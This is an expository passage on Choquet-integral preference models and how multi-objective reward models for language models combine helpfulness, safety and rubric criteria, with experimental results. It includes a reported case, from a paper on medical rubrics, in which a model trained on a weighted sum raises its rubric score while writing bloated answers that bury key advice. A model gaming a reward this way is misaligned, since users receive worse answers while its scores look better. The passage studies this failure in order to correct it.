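Herin also varies the noise for a capacity on five objectives, with ten random data sets at each noise level. Without noise, the algorithm recovers the capacity every time. When the judge misperceives values by up to 0.03, the algorithm selects very few false coefficients. At 0.1, it finds a false interaction among all five objectives, and the sizes of the coefficients vary widely between data sets.

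These simulated judges are very consistent. An error of up to 0.03 in each value has about the same spread as the noise in a logistic model with a sensitivity of 74, and an error of up to 0.1 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 22. The judge who preferred the balanced answer to the cautious one in 65% of comparisons had a sensitivity of 10. The simulated judges can also report indifference, which narrows the coefficients much more than a strict preference does, while people who have to pick one of two answers every time can't.

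### Larger numbers of objectives

The linear programme in step 3 has more than $2^{n+1}$ variables, so it becomes impractical beyond about a dozen objectives. *Learning Preference Models with Sparse Interactions of Criteria* (Herin, Perny and Sokolovska, 2023) replaces it with a series of easier problems. In each round, the penalty on a coefficient is its square divided by its approximate size in the previous round. Coefficients that were small therefore get a heavier penalty, and repeated rounds push them towards zero. Each round has an equivalent form with about one unknown per comparison instead of one per set of objectives. After each round, the algorithm discards coefficients smaller than 0.00001.

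With 22 objectives, the method fits more than four million coefficients in less than 450 seconds, while the direct linear programme gives no solution beyond 17 objectives. Each test uses 500 comparisons with a normally distributed error of 0.03 in each value, which is similar to a sensitivity of 43. The table gives the share of 1,000 new preferences that each model predicts wrongly, averaged over ten simulations:

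| Objectives | Sparse capacity | 2-additive capacity | 3-additive capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| 12 | 4% | 17% | 23% |
| 16 | 6% | 22% | 49% |

With 16 objectives, the 3-additive model is no better than guessing. Overfitting is a likely cause, because the model has 696 coefficients to fit to 500 comparisons. A lack of flexibility cannot explain why it makes more errors than the 2-additive model, since it can represent any 2-additive capacity by setting the coefficients for triples of objectives to zero.

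The simulated capacities also favour the sparse method. If nonzero coefficients are assigned to random subsets of the 16 objectives, only about 0.2% of them belong to single objectives or pairs. A judge with such a capacity would care mostly about large combinations of objectives, and there is no evidence that people judge this way. If real interactions were mostly between pairs, the 2-additive model would have a much smaller disadvantage.

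These tests measure predictions and computing time but not the distance from the true capacity, except in one illustration, where the judge's value is the average of the lowest and highest of eight scores. Herin and colleagues allow both maxima and minima in the formula, and as they raise the penalty, only the two correct terms remain in the model. The same capacity can also be written using only minima, but with many more coefficients. The shorter formula is therefore easier to read, and the interaction indices are the same.

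The method does not enforce monotonicity. To guarantee it, Herin and colleagues return to the linear programme, solve it without the monotonicity constraints, add a constraint that the solution violates, and repeat. With 12 objectives, this takes on average about 152 of the roughly 24,600 constraints and reduces the time from about 20 minutes to one.

### Comparisons that arrive one at a time

Some systems receive preferences continuously, for example from users' feedback. Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2024), in *Online Learning of Capacity-Based Preference Models*, update the capacity after every comparison instead of fitting it again from the beginning. For strict preferences, the update works as follows:

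1. Check whether the current model puts the preferred option ahead by a required margin. If it does, the comparison counts as zero in the averages below.
2. Otherwise, record for each set of objectives how much higher its minimum is for the preferred option than for the rejected one.
3. Average these numbers over all comparisons so far. If a set's average is between −0.01 and 0.01, its coefficient is zero. Beyond that range, the coefficient grows with the excess.

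The table compares this algorithm with a linear programme that uses all the comparisons at once, over 20 simulations with the same normally distributed error of 0.03:

| Objectives | Comparisons | Accuracy, one at a time | Accuracy, all at once | Seconds, one at a time | Seconds, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 88% | 92% | 0.04 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 750 | 84% | 89% | 0.7 | 247 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 79% | no solution | 67 | no solution |

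The algorithm often violates monotonicity during the first 200 comparisons. A variant that keeps a running record of violations and corrects for them almost eliminates them, with about the same accuracy. The study doesn't compare the estimated coefficients with the true ones, so despite the 88% accuracy, the estimated interactions could be as wrong as those of the unpenalised model in the 2025 thesis.

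### Choosing questions to reduce regret

An algorithm can also choose which comparisons to ask for. Benabbou, Perny and Viappiani (2017), in *Incremental Elicitation of Choquet Capacities for Multicriteria Choice, Ranking and Sorting Problems*, do this with minimax regret. Regret here is the value that a judge could lose by taking a recommended option instead of another one:

1. For every pair of options, find the largest amount by which the second could beat the first under any capacity that fits the judge's answers so far.
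2. For each option, take the largest of these amounts over all its rivals. This is its maximum regret.
3. Recommend the option with the lowest maximum regret, and stop if that regret is below a chosen limit.
4. Otherwise, ask the judge to compare this option with the rival that could beat it by the most. Add the answer as a constraint and start again.

Suppose the options are the risky, cautious and balanced answers, and the algorithm starts with no information about the judge. The balanced answer has a maximum regret of 0.3, compared with 0.6 for each of the others. The algorithm therefore has the judge compare the balanced answer with the risky one and then with the cautious one. If the judge prefers the balanced answer both times, its maximum regret falls to zero and the algorithm stops. Help alone and safety alone then each have a weight of at most 0.5, so the interaction could still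 be anything from 0 to 1.

Another judge might prefer the risky answer to both of the others. Two questions can again be enough to make the recommendation certain, but the interaction could be anything from −1 to 0.5, so even its sign is unknown.

The method is designed to stop before the whole capacity is known. Benabbou and colleagues write that determining all of it would take a prohibitive number of questions and is generally unnecessary for a decision. They also adapt the method to ranking options and to sorting them into ordered categories, each covering an interval of overall value.

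Because the algorithm treats every choice as certain, later correct choices may not undo a mistake. The original judge, with weights of 0.3 for help and 0.4 for safety, prefers the balanced answer. Suppose this judge picks the risky answer by mistake in the first question. The algorithm then excludes every capacity that gives help a weight below 0.5, including the true one. If the next question compares the risky answer with the cautious one, the judge correctly prefers the cautious answer, and the algorithm recommends it with a calculated regret of zero. In every remaining capacity, both weights are at least 0.5, so the interaction is zero or negative, although the true interaction is 0.3.

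Herin measures the effect of such mistakes with simulated judges who have 2-additive capacities on five objectives. Each judge chooses among 100 options, none of which is at least as good as another on every objective. After 30 noisy answers, the regret method recommends an option that is, on average, about 16th in the judge's true ranking. The calculated regret falls quickly, but the true regret does not fall with it.

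The thesis proposes an algorithm that tolerates mistakes. It starts with 5,000 random capacities, draws a random pair of options, and splits the capacities by which option they rank higher. If the best capacity on one side contradicts clearly more of the judge's earlier answers than the best one on the other, the algorithm drops the worse side without asking the judge. Otherwise, it asks the judge and stores the answer. After 30 questions, the option it recommends is about eighth in the judge's ranking.

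Herin proves that this algorithm keeps the best of its starting capacities with high probability if it drops a side only when the difference in errors is large enough. Meeting that requirement takes many questions, so this experiment multiplies the required difference by 0.017, and the proof no longer applies.

In another test, Herin compares the estimated weights with the true ones for a model without interactions, a weighted sum of ten objectives. After 68 questions on average, the estimated weights are at an average distance of 0.03 from the true ones, and the model correctly predicts 88.5% of new preferences. A competing method asks 61 questions and finds equally good options, but its weights are at an average distance of 0.07 and its accuracy is 78%. So even when there are no interactions to estimate, two methods can recommend equally good options and have very different errors in their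 weights.

### Neural networks made of Choquet integrals

The methods so far assume that the scores are known. In *Neural Representation and Learning of Hierarchical 2-additive Choquet Integrals*, Bresson, Cohen and colleagues fit the value functions and the capacities together, for a tree of objectives that an expert supplies. Their neural network turns each raw measurement into a score with a weighted sum of S-shaped curves. It then combines scores with 2-additive Choquet integrals, each written as a weighted sum of the scores, the minimum of each pair and the maximum of each pair. The weights must be nonnegative and sum to 1, which guarantees monotonicity throughout training.

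The network learns from comparisons by calculating the values of both options and adjusting all its parameters if the preferred option's value doesn't exceed the other's by a fixed margin. Several sets of weights can describe the same capacity, because the minimum and maximum of two scores add up to the sum of the scores. Bresson and colleagues therefore report Möbius coefficients, which are the same whichever set of weights is used.

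They state in a footnote that the network exactly recovers the model that generated the artificial data, but they give no sample sizes or noise levels. When they train it 100 times on real data about computer processors, the coefficients hardly change. The largest averages 0.169, with a standard deviation of 0.009. This shows that training is repeatable, but the coefficients could still differ for another sample of processors.

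Bresson and colleagues also test predictions on 12 real data sets, with 1,000 random splits into 80% training data and 20% test data. The table gives the share of pairs in the wrong order for six of the data sets, using models without a tree:

| Data | Linear model | Choquet integral | Choquet integral with learned value functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car evaluations | 6.4% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| House prices, Den Bosch | 12.6% | 12.2% | 9.4% |
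| House prices, Boston | 7.9% | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| Breast screening | 26.6% | 26.7% | 23.8% |
| Fuel consumption | 6.4% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Lecturer evaluations | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

Adding interactions to fixed scores makes a large difference only for the car evaluations. Learning the value functions helps more for house prices and breast screening. The study doesn't include an additive model with learned value functions, so we can't tell whether these gains depend on interactions. Diminishing returns on single objectives might explain them and part of the gain for cars.

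### How much flexibility alone can explain

A Choquet integral can fit many more rankings than an additive model, so it may fit better even when the judge's answers have no pattern. With three objectives, there are eight binary alternatives and 48 strict rankings of them that respect monotonicity. An additive model can reproduce 12 of these rankings, while a full or 2-additive capacity can reproduce all 48. With four objectives, an additive model can reproduce 336 of the 1,680,384 such rankings, or 0.02%.

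If a judge ranked all 16 alternatives at random, except for never putting one above another that satisfies the same objectives and more, almost certainly no additive model would fit the ranking. A full capacity would fit it perfectly and would probably contain strong interactions. A capacity's perfect fit to the answers used to estimate it is therefore no evidence of interactions. The capacity also has to predict new answers better than an additive model does.

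### Choquistic regression on benchmark data

Fallah Tehrani and colleagues made this comparison in 2012 with choquistic regression, their logistic model with a Choquet integral. They used nine data sets with four to eight attributes and rescaled every attribute to the same range. The task was to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a job candidate is suitable. They chose the model's maximum interaction size by cross-validation.

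The rivals were ordinary logistic regression, which is linear, and four more flexible methods. Two of the flexible methods used kernels, one used sets of rules and one used decision trees with logistic models at the ends of the branches. The table gives the error rates over 100 random splits, with 80% of the data for training:

| Data | Examples | Logistic regression | Choquistic regression | Best of the four flexible rivals |
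|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, Den Bosch | 120 | 16.2% | 14.2% | 12.4% |
| Processor performance | 209 | 6.4% | 2.1% | 3.4% |
| Breast cancer recurrence | 286 | 27.7% | 25.0% | 25.7% |
| Fuel consumption | 392 | 6.1% | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Employee selection | 488 | 6.6% | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Breast screening | 961 | 16.6% | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Hiring decisions | 1,000 | 28.4% | 28.1% | 29.1% |
| Lecturer evaluations | 1,000 | 16.3% | 13.1% | 14.0% |
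| Car evaluations | 1,728 | 13.3% | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Choquistic regression beat logistic regression on all nine data sets, by 2.8 percentage points on average. It also had the lowest error of all six methods on seven of them. When trained on only 20% of the data, it beat logistic regression by 1.9 points on average but did worse on the processor performance data set.

Only some of these data sets concern what people value. Fuel consumption and cancer recurrence are facts about cars and patients, so interactions in those data are not preferences. The data sets that clearly record human judgements are employee selection, hiring decisions and lecturer evaluations, where the lead over logistic regression was 1.2, 0.3 and 3.2 points respectively.

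The lecturer evaluations, from students on business courses, show how much the result can depend on the task. When Bresson and colleagues used them to separate good evaluations from bad ones, a Choquet integral with fixed scores reduced the error from 16.1% to 13.6%, close to the 2012 result. Learning the value functions reduced it only to 13.5%. But when they predicted which of two lecturers had the higher rating, or the rating itself, the Choquet integral was no better than a linear model. If students strongly valued certain combinations of qualities, we would expect some gain in those tasks too.

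Fallah Tehrani and colleagues support their estimated interactions by discussing examples that seem meaningful and plausible. This is a weak test, because people can often think of reasons both for two attributes to be complements and for them to be substitutes.

Accuracy cannot settle the matter on the real data in Herin's thesis either. Herin turns overall ratings from four data sets into comparisons and fits each data set with seven methods over 100 random splits. With four to seven objectives, the adaptive penalty keeps 5 to 8 coefficients on average, while the model without a penalty keeps 13 to 56. The methods' prediction errors do not differ significantly. Herin takes the short models as a sign that the algorithm finds the combinations that matter. The results are consistent with that reading, but equally consistent with the longer models being right. The short models also contain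 few interactions, because they have little more than one coefficient per objective.

### Judges' awards in divorce cases

The thesis also analyses 647 French divorce cases in which a judge set the compensation that a husband had to pay his former wife. French law lists considerations for setting this amount, such as the length of the marriage, the spouses' health and the effect of childcare on their careers, but gives no formula, so a judge might well give weight to combinations of them. Herin uses 25 variables, including the amounts that the two sides requested and offered, and allows interactions among up to three of them. The models learn from the amounts that the judges set, not from comparisons.

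| Model | Median error, all cases |
|---|---|
| Linear, least squares | 39.0% |
| Linear, ignoring small errors | 34.6% |
| Linear, ignoring small errors, with a penalty | 33.3% |
| Choquet integral, ignoring small errors, with a penalty | 31.8% |

The full method improves on least squares by 7.2 percentage points, but 5.7 of these come from the penalty and a different way of counting errors. Interactions add the remaining 1.5 points, which is less than the variation of about 2.5 points among the five parts of the data used for testing.

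Herin then divides the cases at the median award of €20,000. Above it, the Choquet model contains no interactions and uses only the requested and offered amounts. Below it, the Choquet model has an error of 27.2%, compared with 30.1% for the best linear model, and uses 10 variables instead of 25. This may mean that judges weigh circumstances together in smaller cases. But the division depends on the award, which nobody knows in advance, so it would not help predict a new case.

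The common scale is also doubtful here, because Herin standardises each variable and so assumes that an amount one standard deviation above average matches a health status one standard deviation above average. The cases come from courts across France, so the fitted weights describe many judges together and may not describe any one of them.

### Interactions in a group and in a person

Pooling comparisons from different people can create an interaction that none of them has. Suppose half of a group cares only about helpfulness and the other half only about safety. For each person, the quality they care about adds 4 to the log-odds of preferring an answer and the other quality adds nothing, so nobody's values contain an interaction.

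An answer with only help beats a neutral answer 98% of the time among people who care about help and 50% of the time among the others, or 74% overall. An answer with only safety also beats it 74% of the time overall, and an answer with both beats it 98% of the time. These rates are 1.05, 1.05 and 4 in log-odds. An analyst who fitted one logistic model to the three rates would find an interaction of 0.47 and conclude that the group sees help and safety as strong complements.

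In this example, the test that compares the effect of adding safety to a helpful answer and to a neutral one gives the right result. A safe and helpful answer beats one that is only helpful 74% of the time, the same rate at which an answer that is only safe beats a neutral one. But the test is not reliable for every mixed group, so it is safer to estimate each person's weights separately.

One of Bresson and colleagues' data sources contains separate ratings of argument quality by three people. Compared with a linear model, a Choquet integral with fixed scores reduced the share of pairs in the wrong order from 2.0% to 1.5% for one person, from 6.5% to 6.4% for another and from 9.4% to 7.8% for the third. Bresson and colleagues do not report whether the interactions between objectives were the same for all three people.

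Separate estimates still do not show that an interaction is a stable part of a person's values. It might reflect the wording of the questions or the person's mood that day. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people again and check whether the estimates differ by more than chance would explain. Retraining a network on the same answers, or splitting one set of answers at random, cannot replace a second session.

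Such a study would need a lot of data. For a judge with a sensitivity of 2, the efficient design needed about 1,010 comparisons to detect an interaction of 0.4 in log-odds. Detecting a change of the same size between two sessions would take about 2,020 comparisons in each, because both estimates contain random error. Few people would answer 4,040 questions about one pair of objectives. Researchers could instead ask many people fewer questions each and estimate how much interactions typically change between sessions, but they would learn much less about any one person.

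## How current reward models combine several objectives

Most published reward models with several objectives add them up, even though their developers can pool comparisons from many people and so have far more data than a study of one judge. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) reports that nearly all earlier work on the problem uses a weighted sum. The survey *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) also lists products, strict orders of priority, and safety gates that override the other objectives.

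To see whether a reward $R$ contains an interaction between help and safety, we can compare four answers to the same prompt:

$$D=R(\text{both})-R(\text{help alone})-R(\text{safety alone})+R(\text{neither}).$$

$D$ is zero for every reward that transforms each score separately and then adds the transformed scores, even if the transformations are nonlinear. Such a reward can have diminishing returns on each objective but no interaction between objectives. If $D$ is not zero, the developers may have estimated the interaction from people's preferences or built it into the formula themselves.

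### Weighted sums

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, train language models on medical and scientific questions that have no single checkable answer. For each prompt, a language model writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. A second model, the judge, decides whether a response satisfies each criterion, and the reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response satisfies criterion $j$ and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues chose the weights by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

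Suppose a medical rubric has one essential criterion, telling the user to call an ambulance, with a weight of 1, and four optional criteria with a combined weight of 1.2. A response that satisfies only the optional criteria scores 1.2/2.2 = 0.55, while one that only tells the user to call an ambulance scores 1/2.2 = 0.45. Giving the essential criterion a larger weight would fix this case, but enough additional optional criteria would outweigh it again.

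Developers can also derive the weights from data and still use a weighted sum. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) rated about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules. The more widely a rule's ratings were spread, the less accurately they predicted which response people preferred (the correlation between entropy, their measure of spread, and accuracy was −0.93). ENCORE therefore gives rules with widely spread ratings less weight. The weights measure how reliable the ratings are, not how much people care about each rule.

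In a weighted sum, a criterion's actual influence on the reward can also differ from its stated weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model that scores each criterion by the log of the ratio between its probabilities of "yes" and "no". A criterion's gain is the average score of responses that satisfy it minus the average score of those that do not. With equal weights, satisfying a criterion raises the reward in proportion to its gain. For one judge model, the gains had a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 9.3, so a criterion one standard deviation above the mean counted about 2.5 times as much as one the same distance below.

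Equalising the gains reduced the share of groups of responses ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. Fan and colleagues instead clip extreme scores, using limits estimated from each group of responses, and then average the scores. This ranked responses better than the other methods they tried. It creates no interaction between criteria, because it adjusts each criterion's scores separately. Their test could not have shown that an interaction was needed, because it defines the correct ranking by the number of criteria each response satisfies.

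### Weights that change with the prompt

A fixed weight for safety is too rigid if some prompts are dangerous and others are harmless. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, addressed this with ArmoRM, an influential early reward model with 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They built it in two stages:

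1. Starting from an existing reward model, they trained a linear layer to predict human or AI ratings on each objective.
2. They trained a small network, the gating layer, to read the prompt and produce 19 nonnegative weights that sum to 1. It learned from pairwise preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss.

The reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y)=\sum_i g_i(x)\,\bigl(r_i(x,y)-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\bigr).$$

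The subtraction removes the correlation between each objective and verbosity. It is linear, so the result is still a weighted sum of the original 19 ratings.

ArmoRM's gating layer takes the prompt as input, but not the response. It might give safety a weight of 0.8 for a question about explosives and 0.1 for a question about algebra. Two responses to the same question get the same weights, so extra helpfulness raises the score by the same amount whether the response is safe or unsafe, and $D$ is zero. Like any weighted sum, ArmoRM cannot rank the balanced answer above both the risky and the cautious one.

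ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model that it started from scored 83.6, and a model more than 40 times as large scored 89.3. Compared with the Bradley–Terry model, ArmoRM scored higher on safety (92.2 versus 87.8) but lower on ordinary chat (96.9 versus 99.4). The overall gain combines the effects of the detailed ratings and the gating layer, so it does not show how much the changing weights contributed. ArmoRM estimates its weights from preferences, but its formula cannot represent an interaction between objectives.

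### Products and power means

OpenAI's safe-completion training uses a product. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the reward on safety-related prompts is

$$r=h\cdot s,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both from 0 to 1. A completely unsafe response gets nothing, however helpful it is. An answer with only one of the two qualities gets 0 and an answer with both gets 1, so the interaction is 1, the largest possible. The designers fixed this value. The judge from the earlier examples has an interaction of only 0.3.

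Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives a low reward when either is close to zero, so a bare refusal also gets almost nothing. The helpfulness score therefore gives credit for safe alternatives as well as direct answers. If a direct answer scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, its reward is 0.18, while a safe alternative that scores 0.5 and 1 gets 0.5. But a refusal that scores 0.05 on helpfulness and 1 on safety gets only 0.05, less than the mostly unsafe answer. The product rules out a helpful but unsafe answer only when its safety score is close to zero.

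Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, $\log h+\log s$. If each score is the probability that a response is acceptable on one objective, and these events are independent, the sum is the log of the probability that the response is acceptable on both. Adding transformed rewards can therefore act like a logical "and". But the log reward has diminishing returns and no interaction, since the value of extra helpfulness no longer depends on safety.

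For positive scores, the product and its logarithm rank single responses identically, but they can lead to different behaviour because reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. Suppose one model always scores 0.5 on both helpfulness and safety. A second model always scores 1 on helpfulness, but its safety score is 1 half the time and 0.01 the other half. The second model has the higher average product (0.505 against 0.25), but the first has the higher average log reward (−1.39 against −2.30). A designer who wants to prevent occasional disasters may therefore do better with the log reward, although it contains no interaction between the objectives.

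Xiong and Singh study a family of formulas that includes the weighted sum, the power mean:

$$M_p=\Bigl(\sum_i\alpha_i r_i^{\,p}\Bigr)^{1/p},\qquad p\le1.$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ sum to 1. Lower values of $p$ give more influence to the lowest score. The table applies the formula to two of the earlier answers with equal weights:

| Formula | Risky answer (0.8, 0.2) | Balanced answer (0.5, 0.5) | Interaction between binary objectives |
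|---|---|---|---|
| Average, p = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| p = ½ | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Geometric mean, p → 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 |
| p = −1 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Minimum, p → −∞ | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |

The single number $p$ controls how every pair of objectives interacts, and no permitted value makes two objectives substitutes.

The interactions also have less support than they appear to. For positive scores and finite $p$, a power mean ranks responses exactly as an additive model with curved value functions does, so its interactions could equally be diminishing returns. This equivalence does not hold for the minimum, because raising safety has no effect when helpfulness is the lower score.

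In their main algorithm, Xiong and Singh apply the power mean to a model's average score on each objective, not to each response. A model that gives helpful but unsafe responses half the time and safe but unhelpful ones the other half averages 0.5 on both objectives, so its worst average is 0.5 even though every response scores 0 on one objective. The formula balances objectives across responses but doesn't require any single response to be both helpful and safe. They estimate the weights from how often people mention each objective and suggest that developers could learn $p$ from data too.

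### A transformation from economics

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow a rule from economics: the less a person has of a good, the more an extra unit is worth. Their transformation reduces the benefit of raising a reward that is already above a threshold $\tau$ and can penalise rewards below it more heavily:

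$$T(r)=\begin{cases}U(r-\tau+1) & r>\tau\\ \beta\,(r-\tau) & r\le\tau\end{cases}\qquad U(c)=\frac{c^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma}.$$

When $\gamma=1$, $U(c)$ is $\log c$. They searched over settings and chose $\gamma=1$, $\beta=2$ and $\tau=0$. They transformed only the harmlessness reward, then added it to the helpfulness reward.

Suppose one response scores 2 on helpfulness and −1 on harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 on both. Their plain sums are equal. After the transformation, the first gets 2 − 2 = 0 and the second gets 0.5 + log 1.5 = 0.91, so the less harmful response scores higher. One more point of helpfulness would still add exactly 1 to either total. Maura-Rivero and colleagues criticise plain averages for ignoring dependencies between rewards, but their own formula only makes the return on harmlessness vary with the harmlessness score.

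One experiment compared two versions of Gemma 2B, a small language model, trained with and without the transformation. A larger model judged their responses. Leaving out ties, the version trained with the transformation won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. When ties counted as half a win, its harmlessness win rate was 61%, which implies that more than half of those comparisons were ties. The other version was trained on an equally weighted sum of the rewards, so some of the gain could come from giving harmlessness more weight.

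Removing the extra penalty for harmful responses slightly reduced harmlessness and severely reduced helpfulness, because the model began to avoid answering. Making the reward for harmlessness linear above the threshold had only a small effect. So the experiment shows that a curved reward can improve training without any interaction between objectives.

### When the formula made no difference

*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) compared several formulas for combining objectives. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged pairs of responses on principles such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy, and Williams trained a separate preference model for each principle. He combined the models' scores with a weighted sum, the minimum, a softened minimum, a low quantile, the median and the geometric mean, among others. One formula subtracts a multiple of the variance between the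 scores. With two objectives, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap between their scores, so this formula penalizes imbalance as a 2-additive Choquet integral can, except that the penalty grows with the square of the gap.

All the combinations predicted human preferences better than a single preference model did, but none was much more accurate than the others. When Williams used them to train GPT-2-medium, the differences between the trained models were "indistinguishable from noise", which he found surprising.

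Correlated scores may partly explain why the formulas gave similar results. When responses that do well on one principle usually do well on the others, few responses are one-sided, and the formulas mostly agree. Some of Williams's principles were fairly strongly correlated, although sycophancy was not. GPT-2-medium was also small and old even in 2024, and a stronger model might trade one principle for another in more ways. The experiment shows that the choice of formula can have little effect on a particular set of responses, but not that people value the principles additively.

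### Rubrics whose criteria depend on one another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a much larger effect in an experiment with medical rubrics. The paper trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on a weighted sum of criteria. Another language model then scored it on rubric coverage, the kind of score the training maximises, and on appropriateness, which is based on physician-written criteria that the training did not use.

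| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| After training on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| After training on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on a weighted sum wrote four times as much as the untrained one and often buried the most important advice. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Shortening its answers by 42% did not restore their appropriateness.

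The grouped method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical protocol. A group $I_k$ counts only if the response satisfies every criterion in it:

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k\tilde w_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k\tilde w_k}.$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the response complies with criterion $i$, and $\tilde w_k$ is the total weight of the group. This reward is a capacity in which each group's Möbius coefficient is its share of the weight and all other coefficients are zero. Criteria within a group are complements, and the contributions of different groups add. A language model chooses the groups before training, and the weights come from the original rubric, so no part of this capacity comes from people's preferences.

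ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group, such as "delaying urgent care", that cancels the group's credit. To separate the two changes, the experiment included a version that groups the original criteria word for word. This alone recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. The authors also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how each reward changed, in points:

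| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped word for word | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Under the weighted sum, a response could score higher after losing its key advice and gaining a medical term. Grouping the criteria removes the reward for the isolated term, but most of the penalty for the needless test comes from the failure clause, which adds new content rather than changing how the old criteria are combined.

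Even with ProRubric, appropriateness stayed well below its level before training. The damage from weighted sums depended on the subject. Two judge models, given no rubric, preferred the untrained model's medical answers to those of the model trained on the weighted sum in 66% and 94% of comparisons. For writing and dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model.

In two other rubric methods, the designers chose interactions that make most of the reward conditional on a few criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) multiplies a weighted sum by zero if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more of them. If there is one essential criterion and every verdict is yes or no, this reward is a 2-additive capacity in which each other criterion counts only if the response meets the essential one. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for questions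 about images, adds up positive criteria but cancels their credit if the response falls into a listed pitfall.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, allow weaker links. Their method, GEAR, connects criteria in a graph. For example, the use of evidence may depend on the facts being right. If criterion $i$ depends on criterion $j$, and a judge gives them probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ of being satisfied, GEAR replaces $p_i$ with

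$$\hat q_i=p_i\bigl(p_j+(1-p_j)\lambda\bigr).$$

The factor $\lambda$ is the share of credit that remains when the response fails criterion $j$. Lv and colleagues set it to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a criterion that applies only if another condition holds.

GEAR describes this as a model of whether the criteria are satisfied, but it also changes how much the criteria are worth. Suppose correct facts and good use of evidence have equal weights, and correct facts are a strong prerequisite for credit on evidence. Correct facts alone are worth 0.5, evidence alone is worth 0.1 and both together are worth 1, so the interaction is 1 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Even if the judge is certain that a response uses evidence well, GEAR gives less credit for it when the facts are wrong.

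Lv and colleagues trained two models on each type of reward and averaged their scores over medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Model | Weighted sum | Hard gates | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Hard gates remove all credit for a criterion when its prerequisite fails. They did worse than the weighted sum, so making the interaction too strong was worse than leaving it out. One likely reason is that when a judge wrongly marks a prerequisite as failed, every criterion that depends on it also loses credit.

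### Criteria that tend to be satisfied together

Criteria can be correlated without interacting. For example, a response that gives the correct dose of a drug almost always names the drug too, even if how much people value one doesn't depend on the other.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, model this kind of correlation. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability from answers to questions of different difficulty. Yazdani and colleagues treat the verdicts on a rubric as evidence of a single underlying quality. In the standard two-parameter version of the theory, the probability of satisfying criterion $k$ at quality $\theta$ is

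$$P(c_k=1\mid\theta)=\sigma\bigl(a_k(\theta-b_k)\bigr),$$

where $b_k$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_k$ measures how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. Better responses satisfy more criteria, so the verdicts are correlated. Yet all the evidence about $\theta$ is contained in the weighted sum $\sum_k a_k c_k$. For fixed parameters, the model therefore ranks responses additively.

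On hard criteria in medicine and science, the method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than standard training. This is evidence for weighting criteria by how informative they are, but it doesn't show whether the value people place on one criterion depends on the others.

### One overall score from a judge model

Gunjal and colleagues tried a second way to use a rubric, called implicit aggregation. The judge model sees the whole rubric, with labels such as "essential" and "optional", and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. This produced the best results overall. On 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, training with implicit aggregation led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for training with a judge that saw a reference answer but no rubric.

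The judge may give optional criteria little credit when an essential one is missing, which would be an interaction. Or it may add up the criteria using better weights than the hand-chosen ones. A single rating does not distinguish between these explanations. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, having the judge rate the same criteria as one list recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness, slightly more than grouping them word for word. This suggests the judge was not simply adding up points, but the experiment did not measure which criteria interacted.

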